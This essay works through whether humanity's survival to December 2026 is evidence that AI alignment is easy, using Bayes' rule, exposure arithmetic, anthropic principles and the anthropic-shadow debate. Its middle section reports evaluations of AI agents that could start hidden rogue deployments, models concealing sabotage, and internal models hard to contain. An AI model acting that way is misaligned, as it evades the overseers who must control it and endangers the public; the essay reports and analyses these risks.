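# Can the fact that we are still alive tell us anything about how hard AI alignment is?

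## The question and the tools needed to answer it

AI alignment is the task of making very capable artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. Researchers disagree widely about alignment difficulty, which is how much work and luck that task takes. Those who think it is high warn that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. So far no AI has done so. Judging whether that fact is evidence about alignment difficulty involves AI, probability, and anthropic reasoning, the branch of philosophy concerned with what people can infer from their own existence.

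People give three answers. Some think alignment is probably easier than the pessimists feared, because companies have released increasingly capable systems and humanity is still here. Others think survival shows nothing, because nobody could have observed the alternative. A third group sees survival as a sign of luck. They think dangerous systems could well have arrived by now, and that fortunate accidents explain why they have not.

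### How hard alignment might be

The underlying technical problem is supervision. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the strategy statement of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares it to chess, where a novice will struggle to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, although the reverse is easy. People who train a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position, which is dangerous if the system's goals conflict with theirs.

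Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew an informal scale that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of other projects. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. The steam engine stands for engineering that people got right through trial and error. Apollo stands for a vast and expensive effort towards a clear goal. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It stands for problems that more money and staff may not solve, because they need a new idea.

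*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* makes the scale more exact by asking which technique would suffice to align AI powerful enough to transform the world. Near the easy end, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to favour outputs that people prefer, is enough. Further along, developers also need tools that examine a model's internal processes for signs of deception. At the far end, no technique works even in principle. The essay adds that a technique too weak to align such powerful AI can still make a system look aligned in the short term, which matters when interpreting a good safety record.

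Informed opinion spans much of this range. Evan Hubinger, an alignment team lead at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late 2025 that most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned". But he thought there was still little evidence against a difficulty like Apollo's, because developers had not yet met the hard parts. They could still check a model's work by reading it, and the misaligned behaviour they had found was easy to detect. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes another alignment researcher, Jan Leike, as saying that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not really superhuman. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

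Survival depends on how hard alignment is relative to the effort people make, so a low mark on Olah's scale does not guarantee safety either. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that humanity probably still dies at that level of difficulty unless governments and developers take the risk of extinction more seriously.

Two simplified hypotheses can show how the evidence works. The hard hypothesis is that alignment is hard, so capable AI systems would probably be deadly, and the easy hypothesis is that alignment is easy, so they would probably not be. Most real opinions lie between the two.

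Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. In terms of Bayes' rule, what we observe before then might be about equally likely under either kind of scenario, in which case it would barely change their relative probability.

### Bayes' rule, hazard and exposure

Bayes' rule is the standard method for changing a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of one in five is the same as odds of 1 to 4:

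odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a commuter has heard talk of a bus strike and thinks there is a one in five chance of one today. Buses normally come every twenty minutes. The commuter arrives at a random time, waits ten minutes and sees no bus. The probability of this is 1 if there is a strike and 0.5 if service is normal. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which raises the odds of a strike from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of one in three.

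Now suppose the commuter had come at four in the morning, an hour before the first bus. The road would certainly have been empty with or without a strike, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The commuter would have learned nothing about the strike by waiting ten minutes, or even forty.

For survival the calculation has the same form:

odds of hard against easy, given survival = earlier odds × P(alive today | hard) ÷ P(alive today | easy)

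P(alive today | hard) is the probability that humanity would be alive today if alignment were hard. The corresponding probability if alignment were easy is close to 1, so nearly all the dispute is about P(alive today | hard). Survival is strong evidence that alignment is easy if hard alignment would very probably have killed everyone by now, but weak evidence or none if hard alignment would also have left everyone alive until now. Survival alone cannot favour the hard hypothesis, because hard alignment does not make survival more probable than easy alignment does. Someone who concludes that humanity has been lucky must therefore have had other grounds for thinking the danger was high.

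Two more terms help with the top number. An exposure is an occasion when the catastrophe could really have happened. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of exposure, such as per year or per new AI system. If the hazard rate is a constant h and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − h)ⁿ.

If each exposure carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving five exposures is 59%, and the chance of surviving twenty is 12%. With no exposures it is 100%, whatever the hazard. If the easy hypothesis carries no hazard at all, these figures are also the likelihood ratios of the hard hypothesis to the easy one. A long record of real exposures would then be strong evidence for the easy hypothesis, and a record with none would be no evidence. A chatbot that lacked the ability to kill everyone was not an exposure. Counting years can therefore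 mislead, because a hazard rate per year makes sense only if the years contain comparable danger.

### Evidence that passes through a filter

All of this assumes that the evidence could have come out differently and that someone would have noticed. Sometimes the way people collect evidence rules that out. *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000) gives the example of a fishing net that cannot catch anything shorter than 20 cm. Someone catches a hundred fish with it, and all of them are at least that long. This is no evidence that the lake lacks smaller fish, because the net would have caught only long fish either way. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is 1, and it would still be 1 if the same net caught a thousand more fish.

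Other filters distort the evidence without destroying it. In 1936 a telephone poll by the *Literary Digest* pointed to a victory for Alf Landon in the American presidential election, but Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide. Poorer voters tended to favour Roosevelt and to have no telephone. A pollster who knew about this filter could have corrected for it. Bostrom also imagines an investor who estimates how fast new companies grow by picking names from the Yellow Pages. The estimate is too high because companies that fail early are seldom listed.

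An observation selection effect is a limit on what evidence people can see that arises because someone must exist to see it. The investor can look up the bankruptcies, but nobody can inspect the cases that this effect hides. Bostrom's main example is the evolution of intelligent life on Earth. It would be a mistake to infer from it that such life evolves on most similar planets, since intelligent beings will find themselves on a planet where it did evolve, however rare those planets are. Polling aliens by telepathy would not help, because every one of them would report that intelligent life had evolved on its own planet.

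According to Bostrom, the observation fails to separate the hypotheses only if intelligent life would have evolved somewhere under both of them. If one hypothesis implies that the whole universe would probably have contained no intelligent life, then the fact that anyone exists is evidence against it. Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking and Roger White, argue that the evidence to be explained is that life evolved on this planet in particular, which is more probable if life evolves easily. Bostrom rejects this description of the evidence.

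For AI, it matters whether the evidence is that some civilisation survived or that this one did, and whether anyone would have been around in either case. *Papers by Nick Bostrom* describes a related idea, the anthropic shadow, as an effect that stops observers from seeing certain kinds of catastrophe in their own past.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers who try to state the general rule behind such cases mostly argue over two candidates.

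Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person reasons as if they had been randomly selected from the observers in their reference class in the actual world. A possible world is less credible if only a small share of the class is in the person's situation, but it is not more credible merely because it contains more observers.

SSA's imaginary draw is from a set of observers called the reference class. This class might include every conscious being, only humans, or only people who know certain facts. SSA does not specify which, and the choice can change the answer.

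Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person treats their existence as evidence for worlds that contain more observers who could be them. A world with ten times as many such observers gets ten times the weight.

*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022), an Oxford thesis that defends SIA, gives formulas for both and opens with a coin toss that creates either one person or a million. The version here uses 1,000 instead of a million to make the arithmetic easier to follow. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates one person in a white room, and on tails he creates 1,000 people, each alone in an identical white room. Someone wakes in one of these rooms, knowing the set-up, and wonders how the coin landed.

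If the reference class is everyone in the rooms, SSA keeps the probability of tails at one half. Everyone in the class wakes in a white room whether the coin lands heads (1 out of 1) or tails (1,000 out of 1,000), so waking in one isn't evidence for either. SIA multiplies each prior probability by the number of people who wake in a white room, which gives ½ × 1 for heads and ½ × 1,000 for tails, so the probability of tails is 1000/1001.

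The two rules sometimes give the same answer. Carlsmith describes a coin toss that creates ten people either way. On heads, one person gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. On tails, all ten get red. Under both rules, a person who sees that their jacket is red should assign heads a probability of 1/11, so a person following either rule still uses ordinary evidence.

The reference class starts to matter if the nine people in blue are replaced with nine chimpanzees in the jungle. Under SIA, a human who wakes in a white room should still assign a probability of 1/11. Under SSA, the probability is 1/11 if the reference class includes chimpanzees and 1/2 if it does not, even though nothing about the coin has changed. An AI catastrophe would also change the number of observers, so these puzzles come up in arguments about survival.

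### Surviving so far, surviving later, and surviving like this

Arguments about AI and survival often fail to distinguish three pieces of evidence: that humanity has survived so far, that it has survived in this particular way, and that it will survive in the future. Each has its own likelihood ratio, and the third has not been observed.

LessWrong user embee asked whether others shared the feeling that people had probably got alignment wrong but would survive "for weird anthropic reasons". This resembles quantum immortality, the claim that if every quantum outcome occurs in some branch, a person should expect always to find themselves in a branch where they survive. One reply accepted that future survivors might find a nuclear war or some other collapse in their history, but said they could not credit anthropic reasons for alignment being easy, because whether it is easy is a logical fact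 and not a historical accident. The reply is right that survival cannot make alignment easy. But this doesn't rule out survival being evidence that alignment is easy, since there can be evidence for logical facts, as when a calculator's display is evidence of the answer to a sum.

Nobody has observed future survival, so it can't yet count as evidence about how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and the chance of surviving the century is 10% if it is hard and 95% if it is easy. A person who learned that humanity would survive could lower the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 9.5%, which is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95). A person who hasn't learned this should stay at 50% and put the chance of survival at 52.5%. Using the 9.5% today would treat an assumption of survival as evidence that alignment is easy.

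The manner of survival is evidence that people do have. A passenger who steps off an uneventful flight and one who crawls out of a wreck are both alive, but they have learned different things about the aircraft. For AI the details include which kinds of system came first, how they failed, and whether anything other than luck kept the failures small. On either hypothesis the calculation splits in two:

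P(alive, with these details) = P(alive) × P(these details, given alive)

If observer selection cancels anything, it cancels the first factor. The second factor can still help distinguish between the hypotheses, even for someone who thinks survival alone is no evidence, because survivors could have had many different histories.

We start with what the hard hypothesis predicted for today, because if the likelihood ratio is close to 1, selection effects have little to cancel. We then consider the objection that the dead cannot observe anything, followed by the choice between SSA and SIA. Once we have decided how much weight to give past survival, we can use the record of survival to forecast what happens with the next system, and failures that killed no one can add some of the detail that a count of survivals leaves out. Next, we check whether quantum immortality, lucky accidents or the absence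 of alien AI give us reason to revise the result. Finally, we combine the remaining ratios and work out how far the odds should move.

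## Would we be dead by now if alignment were hard?

On the hard hypothesis, AI systems above some level of capability would probably kill everyone. Whether it predicts that we would be dead by now depends on how likely it is that a system that capable has already existed. Much of the disagreement about what we can infer from our survival comes from different estimates of that likelihood.

### What each hypothesis predicted for today

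Let e be the chance that a system able to kill everyone has already run. Let d be the chance that such a system would have killed everyone by today, given a hypothesis H. Humanity is dead only if both things happened, so

P(alive | H) = 1 − e·d

Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, with d = 0.9 if alignment is hard and d = 0.05 if it is easy. If e = 0.02, the chance of being alive today is 1 − 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.982 if alignment is hard and 1 − 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.999 if it is easy. The likelihood ratio is 0.983, so survival lowers the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 49.6%. If e = 0.5, the chances of being alive are 0.55 and 0.975, and survival lowers that probability from 50% to 36.1%.

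| e | P(alive, if hard) | P(alive, if easy) | Likelihood ratio | Hard hypothesis after survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 49.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.910 | 0.995 | 0.915 | 47.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.988 | 0.785 | 44.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.975 | 0.564 | 36.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.190 | 0.955 | 0.199 | 16.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.950 | 0.105 | 9.5% |

On these assumptions, e must be about 0.38 for survival to lower the probability of the hard hypothesis to 40%. When e is small, d hardly affects the result. Someone who is certain that a capable misaligned system would kill everyone, and so sets d = 1 on the hard hypothesis, still gives that hypothesis a probability of 49.5% after survival if e = 0.02. A confident pessimist can therefore reason correctly about probability and still barely change their view because we have survived.

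Both e and d are easy to misread. e covers every system that has run anywhere, including those used only inside a company, because a system can be dangerous without being released. d is the chance that such a system would have killed everyone by today, and a system with that goal might wait until it was more likely to succeed. Suppose only a third of the danger would have appeared by now, so that d is 0.3 if alignment is hard and about 0.017 if it is easy. With e = 0.5, survival then lowers the probability that alignment is hard only to 46.2%, compared with 36.1% under the earlier values of d.

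Survival is also evidence about e. If e starts at 0.5 and alignment is hard, survival lowers the chance that a deadly system has already run to 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). So a pessimist who says "then the systems can't have been dangerous yet" is reasoning correctly. But the e in the formula has to come from other evidence, such as tests of what the systems can do. Someone who lowers e because humanity survived, and then puts the lower figure into the formula, counts the same evidence twice and will underestimate how much survival shows.

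We have so far treated e as the same on both hypotheses, but it may differ. Perhaps powerful intelligence rests on a simple method that somebody could stumble on. Such systems would probably arrive early and abruptly, leaving little time to practise aligning them, so e would be higher if alignment is hard. Or perhaps hard alignment causes visible failures that make companies hold their systems back, which would make e lower.

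The result depends almost entirely on the value of e on the hard hypothesis. If e is 0.1 on the hard hypothesis and 0.02 on the easy one, the probability that alignment is hard is 47.7%, almost the same as when e is 0.1 on both. The exception is that survival could slightly favour the hard hypothesis if easy alignment had tempted companies into running dangerous systems far sooner. With e at 0.5 if alignment is easy and 0.02 if it is hard, the probability that alignment is hard rises to 50.2%. This cannot happen when exposure is equal, and on these values of d, e would have to be more than 18 times as high on the easy hypothesis as on the hard one, which seems unlikely.

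### Looking for a consistent reason

An exchange on the forum LessWrong in about 2024 was about the value of e, although nobody used the symbol. A user called quila assumed that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, generally remakes the world to suit its own goal once it is created. Quila argued that survivors should therefore expect to find a "consistent underlying reason" for their survival, rather than a long run of separate strokes of luck, such as researchers repeatedly overlooking a method for superintelligence within their reach.

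By default, quila would have expected our survival to come from a long period of work on alignment during which AI made little progress. Instead, AI went from "winters", when funding and interest collapsed, to enormous training runs. Quila therefore suggested that the luck came early. The first breakthroughs could have produced a "seed agent", a goal-directed program that improves itself, but they happened to produce general systems that were not agentic, meaning that they did not pursue goals of their own in the world. Seeing such harmless systems first might inspire people to make the first superintelligence non-agentic too. Quila called the argument a passing intuition and said that no one should assume alignment is easy just because the alternative is death.

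A commenter suspected quila of treating future survival as if it had already happened. Quila replied that the argument was about the past. The commenter then objected that survival is evidence for this explanation only if more agentic systems would already have killed everyone. If they would instead have done so in the next decade, people would be alive now either way.

The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at any AI, that the first general systems are equally likely to be agentic or not. If an agentic start would have given e = 0.5 by now with d = 0.9, and a non-agentic start no danger, survival lowers the probability of an agentic start from 50% to 35%. If an agentic start would have given e = 0 by now, the probability stays at 50%. The commenter held something close to the second view, and thought that misalignment would have killed humanity by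 then in almost no possible histories and that AI was still "one regime change away" from anything that could.

Quila accepted the condition and said it might be met, because superintelligence might need much less computing power than companies were using for the best language models. Quila did not put a probability on this. If it is true, enough hardware has existed for years and only the right method was missing. Someone estimating e in advance would then have had to include the chance that anyone, anywhere, would find that method, and could reasonably have chosen a high figure.

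Even so, survival would mostly suggest that the method is hard to find, rather than tell us about alignment. If e = 0.5 and alignment is hard, nobody ran the deadly system in 91% of the histories that end in survival. The claim about computing power is also difficult to test, because it concerns an algorithm nobody has discovered. It is a reason to keep e above zero, but only a weak reason to set it high.

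The commenter's second point was that people can look directly at why they survived. If a new house goes a year without an electrical fire, that is some evidence that the wiring is sound. If the owner then learns that the power company never connected the house, the year without a fire is no longer evidence about the wiring. Statisticians say that the new information screens off the old. Similarly, people can examine the first general AI systems to see whether they were agentic, instead of inferring it from survival.

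The commenter conceded that our survival can still be slight evidence, because nobody understands the past perfectly, and quila admitted to understanding especially poorly why humanity had lasted this long. The more people know about what the AI systems could do, the less they need to infer from our survival.

Quila's particular explanation is also out of date. By 2026 companies were running language models as agents that carried out long tasks with little supervision. If humanity is still safe from these agents, there must be another reason, such as their limited ability, good safeguards or the agents having good enough goals.

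### Who expected to be dead by now

Some pessimists have made claims about d without giving a date for e. *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, says that a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" could gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. It would need only a moderate channel for influencing the world, such as an internet connection. Yudkowsky's usual example is a system that orders DNA sequences by email as a first step towards nanotechnology. He calls this a lower bound on what a powerful intelligence could do. These claims apply only to systems above a threshold, so they imply nothing about 2026 without a further claim about whether any system has crossed it.

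Yudkowsky has given rough dates elsewhere. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan that misaligned AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if that doesn't happen. In February 2024 he told the *Guardian* that the time remaining looked more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two years or ten.

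Of the forecasts discussed here, the *Guardian* one was the most definite about today, since the two years have passed. How much our survival counts against it depends on how we read it. If the hazard were constant and humanity had an even chance of lasting five years, humanity would have had a 68% chance of lasting until December 2026. Assuming there would be no risk if alignment were easy, survival would then lower the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 40%. A more natural reading is that the danger grows with time and that two years was an unlikely early date. If the forecast gave humanity a 15% chance of dying before now, the probability that alignment is hard drops only to 46%. Both calculations assume that Yudkowsky's dates describe what he expects if alignment is hard, which seems fair given how sure he is that it is.

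Our survival is weaker evidence against other dated forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Someone who believed exactly that scenario expected to be alive in December 2026, so the likelihood ratio for surviving until then is 1.

In another LessWrong argument, about what the language model GPT-4 had shown, one participant who thought alignment was hard said they would not have put much probability on humanity being dead by then. They expected AI to look great "until it explodes", but accepted that survival for another twenty or thirty years would count against their view. If "not much" meant 5%, our survival so far would lower the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 48.7%.

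Their opponent replied that a theory is weak if it allows anything at all to happen before the explosion. For survival, this is only partly right. If two rival theories make the same prediction about survival, our being alive doesn't favor either one. The opponent's better point was that the reasons people give for expecting alignment to be hard often imply things about present systems too, such as how difficult it should be to get a chatbot to do what its users mean. Those predictions can fail while everyone is alive, so they need their own likelihood ratios, separate from the one for survival.

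Some people who expect trouble have said that the test is still to come. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes this point about inner alignment, the problem of getting a model's actual goals to match the ones its training was meant to produce. One of its reasons for expecting difficulty, from a talk at the start of 2024, was that making pre-trained models larger might produce misaligned ones. The speaker gave this a 5–10% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem, but set no deadline. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, also expects the difficulty to come later. He told Transformer that many methods start to break down "once the models are qualitatively very superhuman".

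People have also become more optimistic for reasons other than survival. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. Taking the middle of each range, his odds of extinction fell by a factor of about twelve. With e = 0.02, survival lowers the odds of hard alignment by a factor of only 1.02. The comparison is loose because extinction and hard alignment are different things, but the drop in his odds is far too large for survival to explain. Transformer reports that Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected and was hopeful about using AI to help supervise AI.

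Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. He goes further, arguing that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He thinks no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models are expensive and improve slowly during training. In the formula, this is an argument for both a low e and a low d. If he is right, though, the failures so far were never likely to kill everyone, so alignment deserves little credit for our survival.

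### Could any system up to 2026 have done it?

A system able to kill everyone would need at least a way to act against its developer's wishes and a means of killing people everywhere. Unless it killed very quickly, it would also have to keep operating while people tried to stop it. Evaluators have studied this last requirement most directly.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March 2026. The companies gave it access to the models' written reasoning and to private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents at these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded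 that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust.

A campaign group's summary, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, adds that METR did not think the agents could directly take over. The agents lacked the strategic judgment and reliability to withstand a serious investigation. If they cannot keep a hidden operation going against a determined company, it is hard to see how they could defeat all of humanity. They might conceivably have found some method of mass killing that needed no lasting operation, so this evidence makes e small for early 2026, but not zero.

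METR's access also had limits. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. METR admits that it set a high bar for contesting redactions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions. The exercise did not cover other developers. METR stands by its findings, but it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

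Anthropic's own risk estimates have risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models deployed by the summer of 2025 would take misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model released only to certain customers, to be very low but higher than for earlier models. By August, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also keeping a model it called Model 2 for internal use. That model was only slightly more capable overall than the best released one.

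These ratings are closer to estimates of the product e·d, averaged over the raters' beliefs about alignment, than to estimates of e. With even odds and the values of d used above, the average of d is 0.475, so a 1% risk of extinction would imply an e of roughly 2%, and a 5% risk an e of roughly 11%. Anthropic does not attach such percentages to its verbal ratings. The ratings also cover harms well short of extinction, so the true e could be lower than this conversion suggests. But monitoring and apparently good behaviour lower the ratings, so a system could be able to kill everyone and still receive a low one. The August report relies on such behaviour, treating the lack of observed sabotage as evidence of safety on the grounds that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding it.

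Outsiders have disputed some of Anthropic's reasoning. In its original review of the part of the company's February risk report on AI systems that automate research, METR (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support a conclusion of "very low" risk. This criticism does not imply that METR thought the risk was high. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called some of what he learned from the August report alarming. But in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he wrote that he found the report moderately reassuring overall, provided that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

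A post from Redwood Research disputes how far the assessment of Mythos Preview could be trusted to catch a misaligned model, but adds that current assessments aren't critical, because models of that level seem unlikely "on priors" to cause a catastrophe. The second point matters more for estimating e, because even critics who doubt that Anthropic could detect a treacherous model agree that this one probably couldn't have caused a disaster.

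Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer, argues that more training and computing power may not be enough for language models to make conceptually new discoveries. A method has to find them in a feasible time, since even a program that generates proofs at random would eventually find any given proof. If Ruthenis is right, that is a reason to keep e low. This reason looks weaker after the autumn of 2026, when an unreleased Claude model was used for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But originality in mathematics may not be the bottleneck. Killing everyone would take competent long-term strategy and the ability to stick to a long, messy plan, and training on problems with checkable answers may not teach those skills well.

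The largest uncertainty is about models that few outsiders have seen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources in November. According to them, Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is why e has to include models that nobody outside can use.

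This report makes METR's findings from early 2026 a poor guide to models at the end of the year. It does not show that any model could have killed everyone, which would take more than the ability to break out of a test. A company can find a model too dangerous to sell long before the model could threaten all of humanity. The newest models have also had little time to act, which lowers d for them even if alignment is hard.

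A reasonable estimate of e in December 2026 is a few per cent, such as the 0.02 in the first row of the table. Someone who gives a lot of weight to the accounts from inside the companies might prefer 0.1. This is a judgment from incomplete evidence, and no evaluator has measured e directly. The choice makes little difference, because the probability of the hard hypothesis ends at 49.6% with 0.02 and 47.8% with 0.1. The third answer to the question of survival, that dangerous systems could well have arrived by now and only luck prevented it, requires a much higher e than the evidence about actual systems supports.

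### When survival would start to count

The same formula applies to later dates, with e as the total chance that a deadly system has run by then. If e reached 0.5 in 2030, survival until 2030 would lower the probability of the hard hypothesis from 50% to 36.1%. If e reached 0.9 in 2035, survival until then would lower it from 50% to 16.6%. The 2035 figure already includes the earlier years, so applying both ratios would count those years twice. The dates are only examples.

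The most useful event for raising e that far would be a credible finding, made without relying on survival, that a particular system had the ability to kill everyone and enough freedom to try. Repeated outside assessments like METR's could supply one. Forecasters could help by publishing their own values of e for particular years in advance. Otherwise, after each year we survive, pessimists can say that the systems were too weak and optimists can say that they were well aligned, though neither made a prediction.

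How people had survived would also matter. If governments or companies stopped training more powerful systems, e would barely change, and further years of safety would provide almost no evidence about alignment. If companies ran very dangerous systems but contained them well, e would rise while d fell, whether alignment is hard or easy. Suppose good containment reduced d to 0.2 if alignment is hard and 0.01 if it is easy. Even with e = 0.5, survival would then lower the probability that alignment is hard only to 47.5%, because containment would be the main reason people survived.

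Survival can be weak evidence about alignment even when the risk is unacceptably high. One critic of Anthropic's April assessment did not think the company had a path with more than a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk it imposes below 2%. Suppose that risk were 5% if alignment is hard and zero if it is easy. Humanity would probably survive even if alignment were hard, so survival would lower the probability of hard alignment only from 50% to 48.7%.

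## Does it matter that the dead cannot observe anything?

The survival calculations so far treat being alive as an ordinary observation, like a commuter noticing that no bus has come. But the commuter could have seen a bus, whereas nobody could have observed in December 2026 that AI had killed everyone. Some people conclude that being alive is no evidence about how dangerous recent systems were. The most careful arguments for this view come from research on natural catastrophes, which have a much longer record than AI.

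### Planets that got lucky

Before the collider at Brookhaven in the United States began colliding heavy ions, some people feared that it could destroy the Earth. The collisions might create a small black hole, or a "strangelet", a particle that converts ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Or they might set off vacuum decay, in which space drops into a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the Earth's history, and the Earth is still here.

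In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that this reassurance is worthless as it stands, because observers will always find themselves somewhere that has escaped such disasters, however common they are. In their view, even the nearly four billion years that the Earth has supported life do not seem to rule out that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years. If decay were that frequent, we would have been extraordinarily lucky so far and should expect our luck to end soon.

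They then looked for evidence that this effect could not distort. People on Earth might well have survived a strangelet consuming Neptune, and astronomers can tell that this has not happened to any planet from Mercury to Neptune. Vacuum decay is harder to check, because it would kill any observer at the instant it became visible. For that case they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to produce observers on planets that formed so late, so most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. The Earth's late formation is therefore evidence that decay is rare. They concluded that the average time before a sterilising event is at least 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and at least 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. The bound does not in general cover disasters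 that depend on new human technology.

Tegmark and Bostrom treated the fact that we have survived as uninformative and drew their conclusion from the details of our survival.

### The eruptions missing from a survivor's record

Five years later, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect and gave a simple model of it in *Anthropic Shadow*. Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have come close to wiping out humanity 74,000 years ago. They suppose that the chance of such an eruption in a given period, such as a million years, is P = 0.5, and that humanity's chance of surviving it is Q = 0.1.

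Picture 200 copies of the Earth going through one period. On 100 of them there is no eruption and everyone lives. On the other 100 there is an eruption, and people survive on only 10. That leaves 110 planets with people, and 10 of these have an eruption in their past. In symbols, the chance that a survivor finds an eruption in the record is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 1/11

A survivor who took that frequency for the true chance would estimate 9% when it is really 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier and Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should not trust the historical record to estimate the probability of an event that nobody could survive.

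They thought that this mattered in practice. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be left to look for its crater, so the absence of such craters doesn't show that such asteroids are rare. They raised the same objection to the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees's argument that colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived, and to a later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider. Sometimes other evidence can get around the problem. For example, astronomers can estimate how often stars pass close to one another without relying on the fact that no star has yet flung the Earth out of its orbit.

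Ćirković and colleagues list artificial intelligence among the human-made risks but concentrate on natural ones. Their argument extends easily to AI. If a system kills everyone, the probability of survival, Q, is zero, and they say the record is least trustworthy in that case.

### Two effects that cancel

The fullest reply is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), by the philosopher Teruji Thomas. He accepts that survivors in a world where P = 1/2 should expect to find eruptions in about one period in eleven, but denies that people who find that rate should therefore suspect that P is 1/2.

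He argues that two effects cancel. Life's long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because frequent eruptions would probably have ended it. Given that survival, the observed frequency of eruptions points to a true rate higher than the observed one. The record as a whole therefore supports a true rate close to the observed rate.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose people have lived through eleven periods and find traces of exactly one eruption, so the observed frequency is 1/11. They know that Q is 0.1 and want to compare the hypotheses that P is 1/2 and that P is 1/11.

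| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39.1% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| The record shows one eruption, given survival | 38.6% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.86% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| A coin with chance P of heads gives one head in eleven tosses | 0.54% | 38.6% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

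The second row is the anthropic shadow. Among people who have survived, a record with one eruption in eleven periods is most probable if P is 1/2. But the first row shows that if P were 1/2, there would almost certainly be no survivors to examine the record. When we multiply the two rows together, the evidence favours 1/11 by 72 to 1, just as it would if the eruptions were heads on a harmless coin.

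A longer record doesn't strengthen the case for the shadow. With 110 periods and ten eruptions, the second row would favour 1/2 by more than 800,000 to 1, which would look overwhelming on its own. But the first row would favour 1/11 by about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1. Thomas argues more generally that as the record grows, both effects get stronger and their combined result increasingly favours the observed frequency.

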